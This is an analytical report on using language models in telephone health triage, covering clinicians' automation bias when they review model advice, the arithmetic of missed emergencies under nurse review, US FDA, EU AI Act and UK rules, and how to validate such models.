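The opposing argument is that a well-written explanation makes people trust advice more, whether or not the advice is correct. Digital Health Insights, a news outlet, describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations raised participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the model's diagnosis was right. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Participants often became more confident after reading an explanation, even when it supported a wrong answer.

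Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* appears to describe the same experiment, and reports a more encouraging result for doctors. Their accuracy held steady when they received bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the bad advice more than experienced doctors did. The researchers attribute the difference to clinical experience, which gives a reader something to compare the explanation with.

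Evidence on professionals is otherwise thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but says that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Spitzer's trial of radiologists fits neither argument well, because step-by-step reasoning made them accept right diagnoses more often but didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones.

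### Experts doing their own work

The studies may disagree partly because of who took part. Ziadeh and Knoche found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Of the nine, five recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training but gave them tasks outside their normal work. Three tested experts on work they normally do and found much weaker evidence of the bias. (These groups add up to ten, so either one study was counted twice or the paper contains a miscount.) All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on their own kind of work.

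Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people who gain nothing from checking advice do the minimum. That is encouraging for triage, where nurses have a reason to check because they are responsible for the caller. But the pattern comes from comparing a few studies that differed in many other ways, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

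| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost nearly 37 points on a task from their own profession. Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation could still account for part of the loss, because the participants knew that no patient depended on their answers. It less easily explains why the least experienced were affected so much more. A mammogram reading is also difficult to verify, since a radiologist who doubts it can only look at the same image again.

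### Deciding before seeing the advice

If early advice shapes what a clinician notices, a simple remedy is to have the clinician decide before seeing it. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on a recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. People who formed a view first and then compared it with the model's used the advice more appropriately and made more accurate decisions.

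Wrong advice can still mislead clinicians who have first made their own decision. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with a model's estimates. The model improved their performance overall. But experts also changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing wrong advice, at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%.

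Half of the images had a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the model. The study is only an indirect test of deciding before seeing the advice, because everyone worked in the same order and, after the two-week gap, the experts were probably not comparing the advice with a decision they had just made.

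Researchers measure how far people move towards advice as a proportion:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 in general research on advice and about 0.54 among GPs who assessed cancer risk with a model's help. A weight near one half would usually be a reasonable compromise between two independent opinions.

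Such a compromise can still undo a correct decision. Suppose a nurse estimates a caller's chance of an emergency at 3%, which is above a 2% threshold for referral, and then sees the model's estimate of 0.5%. If the nurse gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.3, the final estimate is 2.25% and the caller goes to hospital. With a weight of 0.54, it is 1.65% and the caller stays at home, even though the nurse has not trusted the model blindly.

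Deciding before seeing the advice may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy considerably if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all if they saw them afterwards. These findings are compatible, because a clinician who has already decided is less likely to be swayed by any advice, right or wrong. In telephone triage, a nurse who must reach a disposition before seeing the model's has also done the whole job already, so the model can improve safety but cannot save her much time.

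#### A traffic light from other models

A different remedy is to warn clinicians about particular recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI. They evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families.

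Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising result among the remedies, since the ratings direct doctors' attention to the few recommendations that need checking. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so either could have caused the improvement.

The planted errors probably made the task easier for the other models. The researchers inserted these errors into the recommendations rather than using mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, so a model that read the case afresh could well notice that the recommendation did not fit. Real errors may come from an ambiguous description or a missing fact, such as a fall the caller never mentioned, that would mislead all four models. The light would then be green for a recommendation that the doctor should question.

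### The arithmetic of review

Three proportions determine how many emergencies a model and a reviewing nurse miss together. Let m be the share of emergencies that the model misses, c the share of those misses that the nurse catches, and o the share of the model's correct urgent recommendations that the nurse wrongly lowers. Then

Share of emergencies missed = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)o

The first term covers the model's errors that the nurse doesn't catch, and the second covers errors that the nurse introduces. If m is 5%, c is 60% and o is 1%, the total is 2% + 0.95%, or about 3%. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls with 2,000 emergencies, the model misses 100 emergencies. The nurse catches 60 of them but wrongly lowers the urgency of 19 others that the model had rated correctly, so 59 callers with emergencies do not get urgent care.

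| Model misses (m) | Nurse catches (c) | Nurse wrongly lowers (o) | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.95% |
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 5.80% |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 1.39% |

In the last two rows, the nurse and model together miss more emergencies than the model would alone. Review reduces missed emergencies only if o is smaller than mc / (1 − m), which is about 3.2% for a model that misses 5% and 0.6% for one that misses 1%. As a model improves, it makes fewer errors for a nurse to catch and more correct recommendations that a nurse could wrongly overrule, so the nurse has to be more careful about overruling it.

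The English calls that were triaged twice give a rough estimate of o, with a call handler and scripted software in place of the model. Among patients whom emergency staff later rated as immediate or very urgent, the call handlers and software had under-triaged 5.3% and the clinicians 16.4%. Those figures put o between 11.7% and 17.3%, whatever the value of c. Some of these patients may have got worse after the clinician rang, and part of the clinicians' job was to reduce urgent referrals.

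A service could set o to zero by forbidding nurses to lower urgent recommendations. In the example, this would prevent 19 missed emergencies but leave all 9,800 unneeded referrals. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as an unneeded referral, preventing those 19 is worth as much as avoiding 950 unneeded referrals. The ban then does more harm than good if nurses would have removed more than about 10% of the 9,800.

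Under this formula, a persuasive rationale that makes nurses trust all advice more will increase missed emergencies by lowering c, but also reduce them by lowering o. With m at 5%, there are 19 correct urgent recommendations for each missed emergency, so a fall of half a percentage point in o offsets a fall of 9.5 points in c. Such a rationale could therefore leave nurses noticeably worse at catching the model's mistakes and still reduce the total number of missed emergencies. An experiment that only measures how people respond to wrong advice cannot detect that reduction.

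#### One miss in a thousand calls

If 2% of calls are emergencies and the model misses 5% of them, it misses one emergency in every 1,000 calls. A nurse who reviews 50 calls a shift will see a missed emergency about once every 20 shifts. Reviewing only the calls that the model classifies as non-urgent makes missed emergencies only slightly more frequent. With a specificity of 90%, the model classifies 88,300 of 100,000 calls as non-urgent, and 100 of these are emergencies, or one in 883.

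This makes it hard to stay vigilant. On nearly every call, a careful check for a missed emergency finds nothing, and the nurse would have been just as correct if she had accepted the model's reassurance without checking. She may never learn about the one caller for whom it was wrong. Dispatchers in Copenhagen had reason to discount alerts because they saw mostly false alarms, whereas a triage nurse would have reason to accept the model's reassurance because it would mostly be correct. If c gradually fell from 60% to 20%, the number of missed emergencies in 100,000 calls would rise from 59 to 99, almost as many as the model would miss without a nurse. The service might not notice, because the other 99,900 or so calls would look the same.

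The experiments do not measure c under these conditions. The Pakistani doctors received wrong advice in three of six cases, the mammogram readers in 12 of 40, and the radiologists with GPT-4 in at least a fifth. Errors this frequent could make participants suspicious, yet many still followed the wrong advice. A nurse on a real line has a stronger motive to check, since the caller could come to harm, but far less reason to expect an error on any particular call.

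## What American, European and British rules ask of explanations and human review

Lawmakers rely on clinicians to review a model's recommendations, but a nurse who almost never sees the model miss an emergency has little reason to look for such errors. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI must test it and design it so that people can oversee it. In England, manufacturers and health services must list what could go wrong and show how they control those risks.

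### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains its reading of the law in guidance that does not bind anyone. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
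2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a criterion is a device, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

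The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let professionals do, so a maker does not have to show that nurses read the stated basis or catch errors with it. The FDA does say that some developers may need usability testing. As a safeguard, the law lets the health secretary withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

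#### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026, and made a minor correction to the new version later that month.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| A single specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
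| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA deleted this statement and will leave some risk scores alone |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single output or an urgent decision | More likely with an urgent decision |
| Account of how the software works | Inputs, logic, data and validation in plain language | The same topics, but less detail and the most relevant information first |

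In 2022, the FDA applied the time-critical limit under both the third and fourth criteria. The revision removed it only from the third, although the law firm Covington (2026) describes the limit as having moved from the third to the fourth. Time-critical software therefore still fails the fourth criterion, as it did before. Nearly all of the FDA's examples of such software still cite both criteria.

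The change for single recommendations matters more. In 2022, the FDA argued that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information than to accept an item on a list. But radiologists in Spitzer's trial followed GPT-4's wrong advice more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses than as a single answer. This is one experiment with few wrong answers, but it gives little reason to regret the deletion.

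The FDA still argues that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, which increases automation bias. The paper it cites on automation bias dates from 2004. Rosbach's later experiment with pathology experts only partly supports the argument. Time pressure led to larger errors when the experts abandoned correct answers, but it did not make them abandon correct answers more often.

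BioWorld reported that Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, criticized the time-critical limit in 2022 for adding to what Congress had written. His objection is stronger against the third criterion, which does not mention review, than against the fourth. It seems reasonable to read the fourth criterion's call for independent review as excluding cases where someone has no time to review a recommendation.

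### A triage model for American nurses

An American advice line might use a model like Alberta's, which reads a nurse's note during the call and recommends one disposition. The model would meet the first two criteria, because a written list of symptoms is medical information. The FDA counts registered and licensed practical nurses as health professionals, but it would not count unlicensed call handlers like those at NHS 111, so the same model would be a device if the line gave it to them.

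The third and fourth criteria are harder to meet. "Go to the emergency department now" is a specific directive, and the FDA overlooks such directives only when the decision is not time-critical. The FDA illustrates this limit with pairs of similar products.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA does |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
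| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain from an injury or another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

Telephone triage mostly deals with the next 24 hours. The devices the FDA lists also include an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre and software that warns a professional of a possible stroke or sepsis. The Copenhagen alerts would fall into much the same category. A triage model that gave the nurse a ranked list of dispositions would avoid the problem of issuing a single directive but still support time-critical decisions.

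A model that recommends dispositions during live calls is very likely to be a device under the current guidance. A maker is unlikely to avoid this by stating that the model is only for non-urgent calls, because the service doesn't know which calls are non-urgent until somebody has triaged them.

Covington notes that the FDA has never defined "time-critical", and this leaves a gap for advice lines. The exemption's limit depends on how urgent the decision is, but a nurse's time also depends on how many people are waiting. She may have no more time to check advice about a rash than advice about chest pain. A product for chronic conditions could qualify for the exemption even if the nurses using it were too busy to review its advice.

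#### What counts as a reviewable basis

The FDA recommends that the software show how its logic applied to the particular patient, for instance by matching the patient's details to criteria in a guideline. ALLMTS comes very close to this by naming the protocol question that determined the disposition. The FDA also recommends that the output identify missing information, which ALLMTS cannot do without the "unknown" answer that its developers are working on.

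The Alberta model has a different problem, which is that nobody has shown that the variables named in its generated rationale, such as an infant's gasping, influenced its recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because it does not reveal the key variables that influenced its advice. The FDA's guidance does not set out a test for whether the variables named in a rationale influenced the advice. Usability testing could show that nurses understand the rationale, but they might understand it equally well if it misstated what influenced the recommendation.

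Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, welcome much of the revision but worry that risk scores could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Explanations do little to prevent this. If a model gives a caller a 1% chance of an emergency, a nurse can check the symptoms it used and the guideline it cites, but she cannot tell from one call whether the right figure was 1% or 3%. With a referral threshold of 2%, that difference determines whether the caller goes to hospital.

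### A triage model for American callers

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers is a device, no matter how clear its explanations are, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. Covington points out that the January revision left the regulatory status of symptom checkers and health chatbots unclear.

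In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a framework in which risk rises with how far the software directs or takes action and with how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA asks how to weigh under-escalation against over-escalation in triage, and whether output for patients is inherently riskier than output for professionals. To answer the first question usefully, the FDA would have to set the relative weight of the two errors or make developers state the weight they use.

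National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* makes the usual argument that a professional may be better able to recognise a questionable answer than a patient, who may rely on it more heavily. ChatGPT Health's advice on ketoacidosis is a good example.

The FDA is also considering whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes the output less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That instruction should probably count for little in triage, because callers want to know how soon to see a doctor, and telling them to talk to one without saying when does not correct a wrong time limit.

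The paper does not change the rules, but the head of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the aim is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that the agency had received hundreds of them.

### Emergency triage in the EU's AI Act

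The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes emergency triage in its list of high-risk uses of AI. The entry covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". According to the preamble, systems for emergency calls and dispatch make decisions in situations critical to people's life and health. The entry is in the section on access to essential services, which fits triage because a wrong disposition can keep someone from care.

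The EU AI Act applies to systems that infer their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A script like NHS Pathways would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though it can also miss emergencies. ALLMTS would probably fall within it, because it uses a language model to answer the protocol's questions.

#### Whether an advice line is covered

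An advice line that people ring when they do not think they have an emergency is a borderline case. Every part of the entry includes the word "emergency", and a caller asking about paracetamol has not made an emergency call in the ordinary sense. But the line has to identify emergencies among its callers, and NHS 111 sends many callers straight to emergency care.

The second reading seems better for a system that can send an ambulance or direct a caller to an emergency department. If the number dialled determined whether the rules applied, a service could avoid them by sending callers to a different number. A system that only sorts requests for routine appointments is harder to describe as emergency triage.

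The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health, so a model that estimates how ill a caller is could hardly use this exemption.

#### Oversight and explanation

Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, test the system and state its accuracy. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of possible automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The service that uses the system has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

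The Act also requires makers to give the service enough information to interpret the output. If a decision based on a listed system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask the service to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A caller wrongly told to stay at home might use this right afterwards, but it does not give the nurse a faithful explanation of the output during the call.

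#### Medical devices and the new dates

Triage software is normally also a medical device under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main classes. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess devices in class IIa or above, and AI that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act.

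Much of the argument about advice lines therefore affects when and how the duties apply more than whether they apply. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage model may fall into both categories, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The caller's right to an explanation applies only to listed uses.

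The device route may also become less demanding. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

### British device and clinical-safety rules

As of the beginning of 2026, triage software in Great Britain comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implemented older European directives. The regulations put much of this software in class I unless it allows direct diagnosis. The manufacturer of a class I device declares that the device meets the requirements and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), without the independent assessment that the same product would usually need in the EU.

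The MHRA has planned since 2021 to put riskier software in higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission on AI in healthcare to recommend a new framework in 2026.

In England, two clinical risk management standards apply regardless of device class. DCB0129 is for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 is for the organisations that use it. Both cover scripts as well as AI. Each organisation needs a hazard log, a safety case that sets out why the remaining risk is acceptable, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

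One hazard of a triage model would be that it recommends home care for a caller with sepsis. The team would rate how severe and how likely the harm is, then list controls, such as having a nurse review every recommendation. The manufacturer must also verify that its controls work. Doing this properly would mean measuring how many of the model's errors nurses catch. But the standards set no minimum catch rate, and a team could rely on its own judgement to claim that review reduces the risk.

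In UK data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, under rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. A nurse's approval might not count as meaningful involvement if the nurse approves every recommendation within seconds.

### What the rules assume about a busy nurse

The best argument for the American exemption is that professionals have always used textbooks and printed protocols without the FDA's approval. A nurse who can see the rule, the patient's details and the source can apply her own judgement, and she remains responsible for the result. Requiring approval could also delay corrections like the question NHS England added after William Mead's death. These are good arguments for exempting a tool that recommends a treatment from a published guideline to someone with time to read it. The FDA has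 largely confined the exemption to such tools, so it treats live triage more strictly than a reader might expect from the exemption's wording.

An advantage of the European approach is that testing and oversight can catch different errors. It takes a test on many cases to reveal that a model misses 5% of emergencies, but perhaps only a person on the call will notice that a caller sounds much more ill than the note suggests. However, the Act relies heavily on awareness to counter automation bias, and awareness did not protect the Pakistani doctors whose training had covered this risk.

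Of these rules, the English requirement for hazard logs comes closest to a check on how well the nurse's review works, because it treats the review as a control that can fail. It also leaves the most to local judgement, and if the model is a class I device, a service may buy it before anyone outside the company has assessed it.

None of these rules specifies how much time the nurse should have, so a service could describe either a two-minute check or a 20-second one as human review. In the example of 100,000 calls, the model rated 88,300 as non-urgent, including 100 emergencies. If a nurse spends two minutes on each of these calls going back through the more urgent questions, review takes about 2,940 hours. If she catches 60 of the 100 emergencies, she finds one for every 49 hours of checking. At 20 seconds a call, review would take about 490 hours, but she could hardly ask the caller anything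 and would probably catch fewer emergencies.

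## Validation before a triage model handles calls

None of these rules specifies how many calls a model must triage correctly before a service relies on it, and few medical AI products have had such a test. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. About 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three devices. An advice line that wants better evidence will have to gather much of it itself.

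### Six stages and their stopping rules

A sensible programme begins with tests that cannot harm callers and moves to live use only if those go well. Published guidance covers parts of this process. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, and TRIPOD-LLM adapts it to language models. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for brain scans, says DECIDE-AI covers the reporting of early clinical evaluations, including safety and human factors. The review also recommends running the model silently before live use, then comparing clinicians with and without it, then monitoring.

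These checklists set out what researchers should report. A study can follow them perfectly and still find that its model is dangerous. The stopping rules in the table are therefore inferences, not requirements from the checklists.

| Stage | Question | Stop if | Basis for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past calls | Does the model recognise emergencies in this service's calls? | Severe under-triage could exceed the agreed limit | TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM, for reporting |
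| Interactive tests | Does it obtain facts that callers don't volunteer? | It misses more scripted emergencies than the service's nurses do | Inference from studies of users |
| Silent running | Does it work on live calls? | Results are clearly worse than on past calls, or calls go unprocessed | Recent work on silent trials |
| Nurses and planted errors | Do nurses triage better with it? | They miss more emergencies than they do alone | DECIDE-AI, for reporting; planted errors are an inference |
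| Controlled rollout | Is the service at least as safe with it? | The results cannot rule out an unacceptable rise in missed emergencies | General advice on randomised trials |
| Monitoring | Does it stay safe? | Sensitivity or the nurses' catch rate falls below the agreed level | General advice on monitoring |

The service should set the limits for acceptable performance before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets.

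### Deciding which disposition was right

Every stage needs a reference standard. Patient outcomes are an imperfect one because they depend partly on the advice given. Suppose a nurse sends a caller with a kidney infection to a doctor the same day, and antibiotics prevent sepsis. If the model would have recommended home care, its advice will look safe because the caller did well after following the nurse's advice. Silent running has the same weakness, since callers still act on what the nurse tells them.

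Some callers also don't follow the advice. Vainio, Soininen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage*, cite a study in which 66.5% of patients complied when telephone triage sent them to an emergency department. Measuring need by attendance would therefore miss some people who needed to go but stayed at home.

Records are also incomplete and may omit patients who use a private clinic or a hospital in another region. Suppose a service follows up 1,000 callers whom the model would have kept at home, traces 900 of them and finds two emergencies. Two more emergencies among the 100 untraced callers would double the number of misses.

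An expert panel avoids these problems, but its members disagree. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians assigned one of four urgency levels to written psychiatric cases. Two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time on average. The choice of standard also affected the main result. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of the cases that the researchers had defined as emergencies, but 8.1% of those that at least 75% of the clinicians had rated as emergencies.

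Mistakes by the panel also limit what a test can show. If nine of the 300 cases that a panel classes as emergencies are not emergencies, a perfect model will appear to miss 3%. Reviewers can correct this by re-examining the apparent misses, but if they re-examine only those, the miss rate can only fall. They should also re-examine some cases in which the model and the panel agreed, without being told which cases those are.

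*High Time for Pathology AI* lists expert consensus, additional tests and patient outcomes as possible standards for tasks on which experts disagree. For telephone triage, it seems best to combine expert consensus with patient outcomes. At least three clinicians, including a telephone nurse and an emergency doctor, would listen to each recording up to the point where the nurse gives advice. They would rate the call separately, without knowing the nurse's disposition, the model's disposition or the patient's outcome. If they settled on two neighbouring levels, the service would accept either.

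The service would then link the calls to ambulance, hospital and death records for the 72 hours after each call. It would look for conditions that needed immediate treatment, such as a stroke, rather than for any hospital attendance. It would also ring back a random sample of callers whom both the nurse and the model had judged safe to stay at home, because emergencies that both missed are the hardest to find.

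Validation should report the model's errors against the panel's judgement separately from its errors against the caller's eventual diagnosis. If the panel hears an emergency in a call that the model rated as non-urgent, the model misjudged facts it had, and the service can fix the error by changing the model or its threshold. If the panel hears nothing alarming and the caller turns out to have a torn aorta, either nobody asked the right question or nobody could have known. Fixing this kind of error may require adding a new question.

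### How many emergencies a test needs

If a model misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it misses none of n independent emergencies is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a model misses none of n emergencies, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For a model that misses none of 300 emergencies, the bound is 1%. If 2% of calls are emergencies, a service needs about 15,000 consecutive calls to collect 300.

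A smaller test can mislead. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested language models on 300 messages that patients had sent to a medical website. The four leading models made no severe under-triage errors, and the paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0%, although only 26 of the messages described emergencies.

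That interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases. If those cases contain no errors, the samples can't either. The formula gives an upper bound of 3/26, or 11.5% (an exact calculation gives 10.9%), so the result is compatible with severe under-triage in one in ten emergencies. Zhou and Li warn that it does not guarantee safety. The same four models also under-triaged between nine and 15 of the 26 emergencies by one level. Two researchers who were not clinicians had decided the correct answers.

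A model will probably miss something in a large test, and each miss raises the number of emergencies needed.

| Emergencies missed | Emergencies needed for an upper bound of 1% | Calls, if 2% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 23,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 775 | 38,750 |

Planning for the first row, which allows no misses in 300 emergencies, is risky even with a good model. A model that misses 0.5% of emergencies has only a 22% chance of missing none in 300, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. Repeating the test until a version passes is worse. If ten versions each miss 1% of emergencies and each is tested on 300 new ones, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

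A 1% limit is reasonable for severe under-triage, but applied to under-triage of any size it would be much stricter than the standard NHS 111's call handlers and clinicians met. For smaller errors, comparing the model with the service's own nurses on the same calls makes more sense.

The emergencies also have to come from different patients. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 415 emergency trials, but did so by giving the same 28 vignettes to 15 chatbots. If the trials had been independent, the interval around the 5.5% estimate would have been roughly 3% to 8%. The published interval, which accounts for the repetition, is 1.8% to 15.9%.

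#### Children, languages and other groups

A model can perform well overall and still be unsafe for one group of callers. If ten of the 300 emergencies involved callers who used an interpreter, and the model missed none of those ten, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group would still be about 26%.

Suppose children account for a fifth of calls and 1% of the calls about children are emergencies. A bound of 1% for children would then require 30,000 calls about children, or 150,000 calls in all. A bound of 5% would require only 60 emergencies among children, which 30,000 calls in all should provide.

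A service can shorten this by searching hospital and death records for past emergencies among children, people who needed an interpreter, and people who could not describe their own symptoms. It can then measure the model's sensitivity for each group on those cases, and its specificity on a random sample of the group's other calls. If a group still has too few emergencies, the safest course is to keep sending its callers to a nurse who works without the model. The ALLMTS results, for example, cover only adults.

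### Testing on past calls

The calls used for validation should come from the service that will use the model. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* quotes a researcher who warns that an AI tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. Advice lines also differ in their callers, accents, triage dispositions and local services.

The test calls should be more recent than the training calls and come from different patients. The model should receive only what the nurse knew before deciding, because a finished note may already be slanted towards the nurse's decision. The test should use the same prompt and urgency scale that the service will use, since changing the answer format alone can change the measured error rate.

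At 10 minutes per call, a panel of three would need a combined 7,500 hours to review 15,000 calls. It is more practical to review every call that appears urgent from the nurse's assessment, the model's output or hospital records, plus a random sample of the rest.

Under TRIPOD-LLM, researchers should report the model's version, the dates of the data, how well the human assessors agreed and how the system should handle poor or missing input. The last item may be the most important for an advice line, but Weilnhammer and colleagues marked it "not evaluated" in their checklist because every message contained all the relevant facts.

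#### The same illness in different words

A model's advice should not change when only the caller's manner changes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite medical cases. Some rewrites switched or removed the patient's gender, and others made the description more emotional or hesitant. Five language models and a panel of ten physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral.

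GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the physicians (90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the cases were rewritten so that the patient used emotional, colourful language. The rewriting might have changed the medical facts by accident, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same.

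| | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The comparison with physicians is somewhat unfair because the researchers selected cases in which physicians' judgments were stable. The models are also old. The researchers counted both a clinic appointment and an emergency department visit as seeing a clinician in person, so the study does not show how often a change of tone would turn an emergency into an appointment. Still, the range from 1.3 to 14.2 points is a good reason to test each model, since the two least stable ones would be a poor choice for a line whose callers are often frightened.

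A service can test the model on transcripts of its own calls. It should first run each transcript several times unchanged, to see how much the model's answers vary, and then change the tone, the dialect, the patient's gender or a relative's opinion. Clinicians would check that each rewrite preserves the medical facts. The important result is how many emergencies drop below the threshold for urgent care after these changes.

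### Tests with people on the line

On a recorded call, a nurse has already asked the questions. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a 2026 trial by Bean and colleagues that tested what happens when people have to supply the facts themselves. The researchers gave adults common medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a language model or their usual sources to decide whether and where to seek care.

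The language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but was much less accurate when participants supplied the information. Participants left out details or misinterpreted its first answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms.

The trial's participants were acting out a scenario, and a nurse would have asked for information that most of them didn't know to volunteer. But the trial shows that a model can score well on complete cases and still give poor results in use, which is the main argument for testing it in conversation before it handles real calls.

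Zhu and colleagues had each model play the triage clinician and ask a simulated patient up to ten questions. Every model had obtained about 19% of the facts the patient could reveal after two questions, and about 53% after six. The models had separated only by the tenth question, with totals from 58% to 68%. A short interview would therefore have made them look equally good. If the interview had no limit, the model that asks the most questions would have an advantage, so the nurses and the model should have the same time limit.

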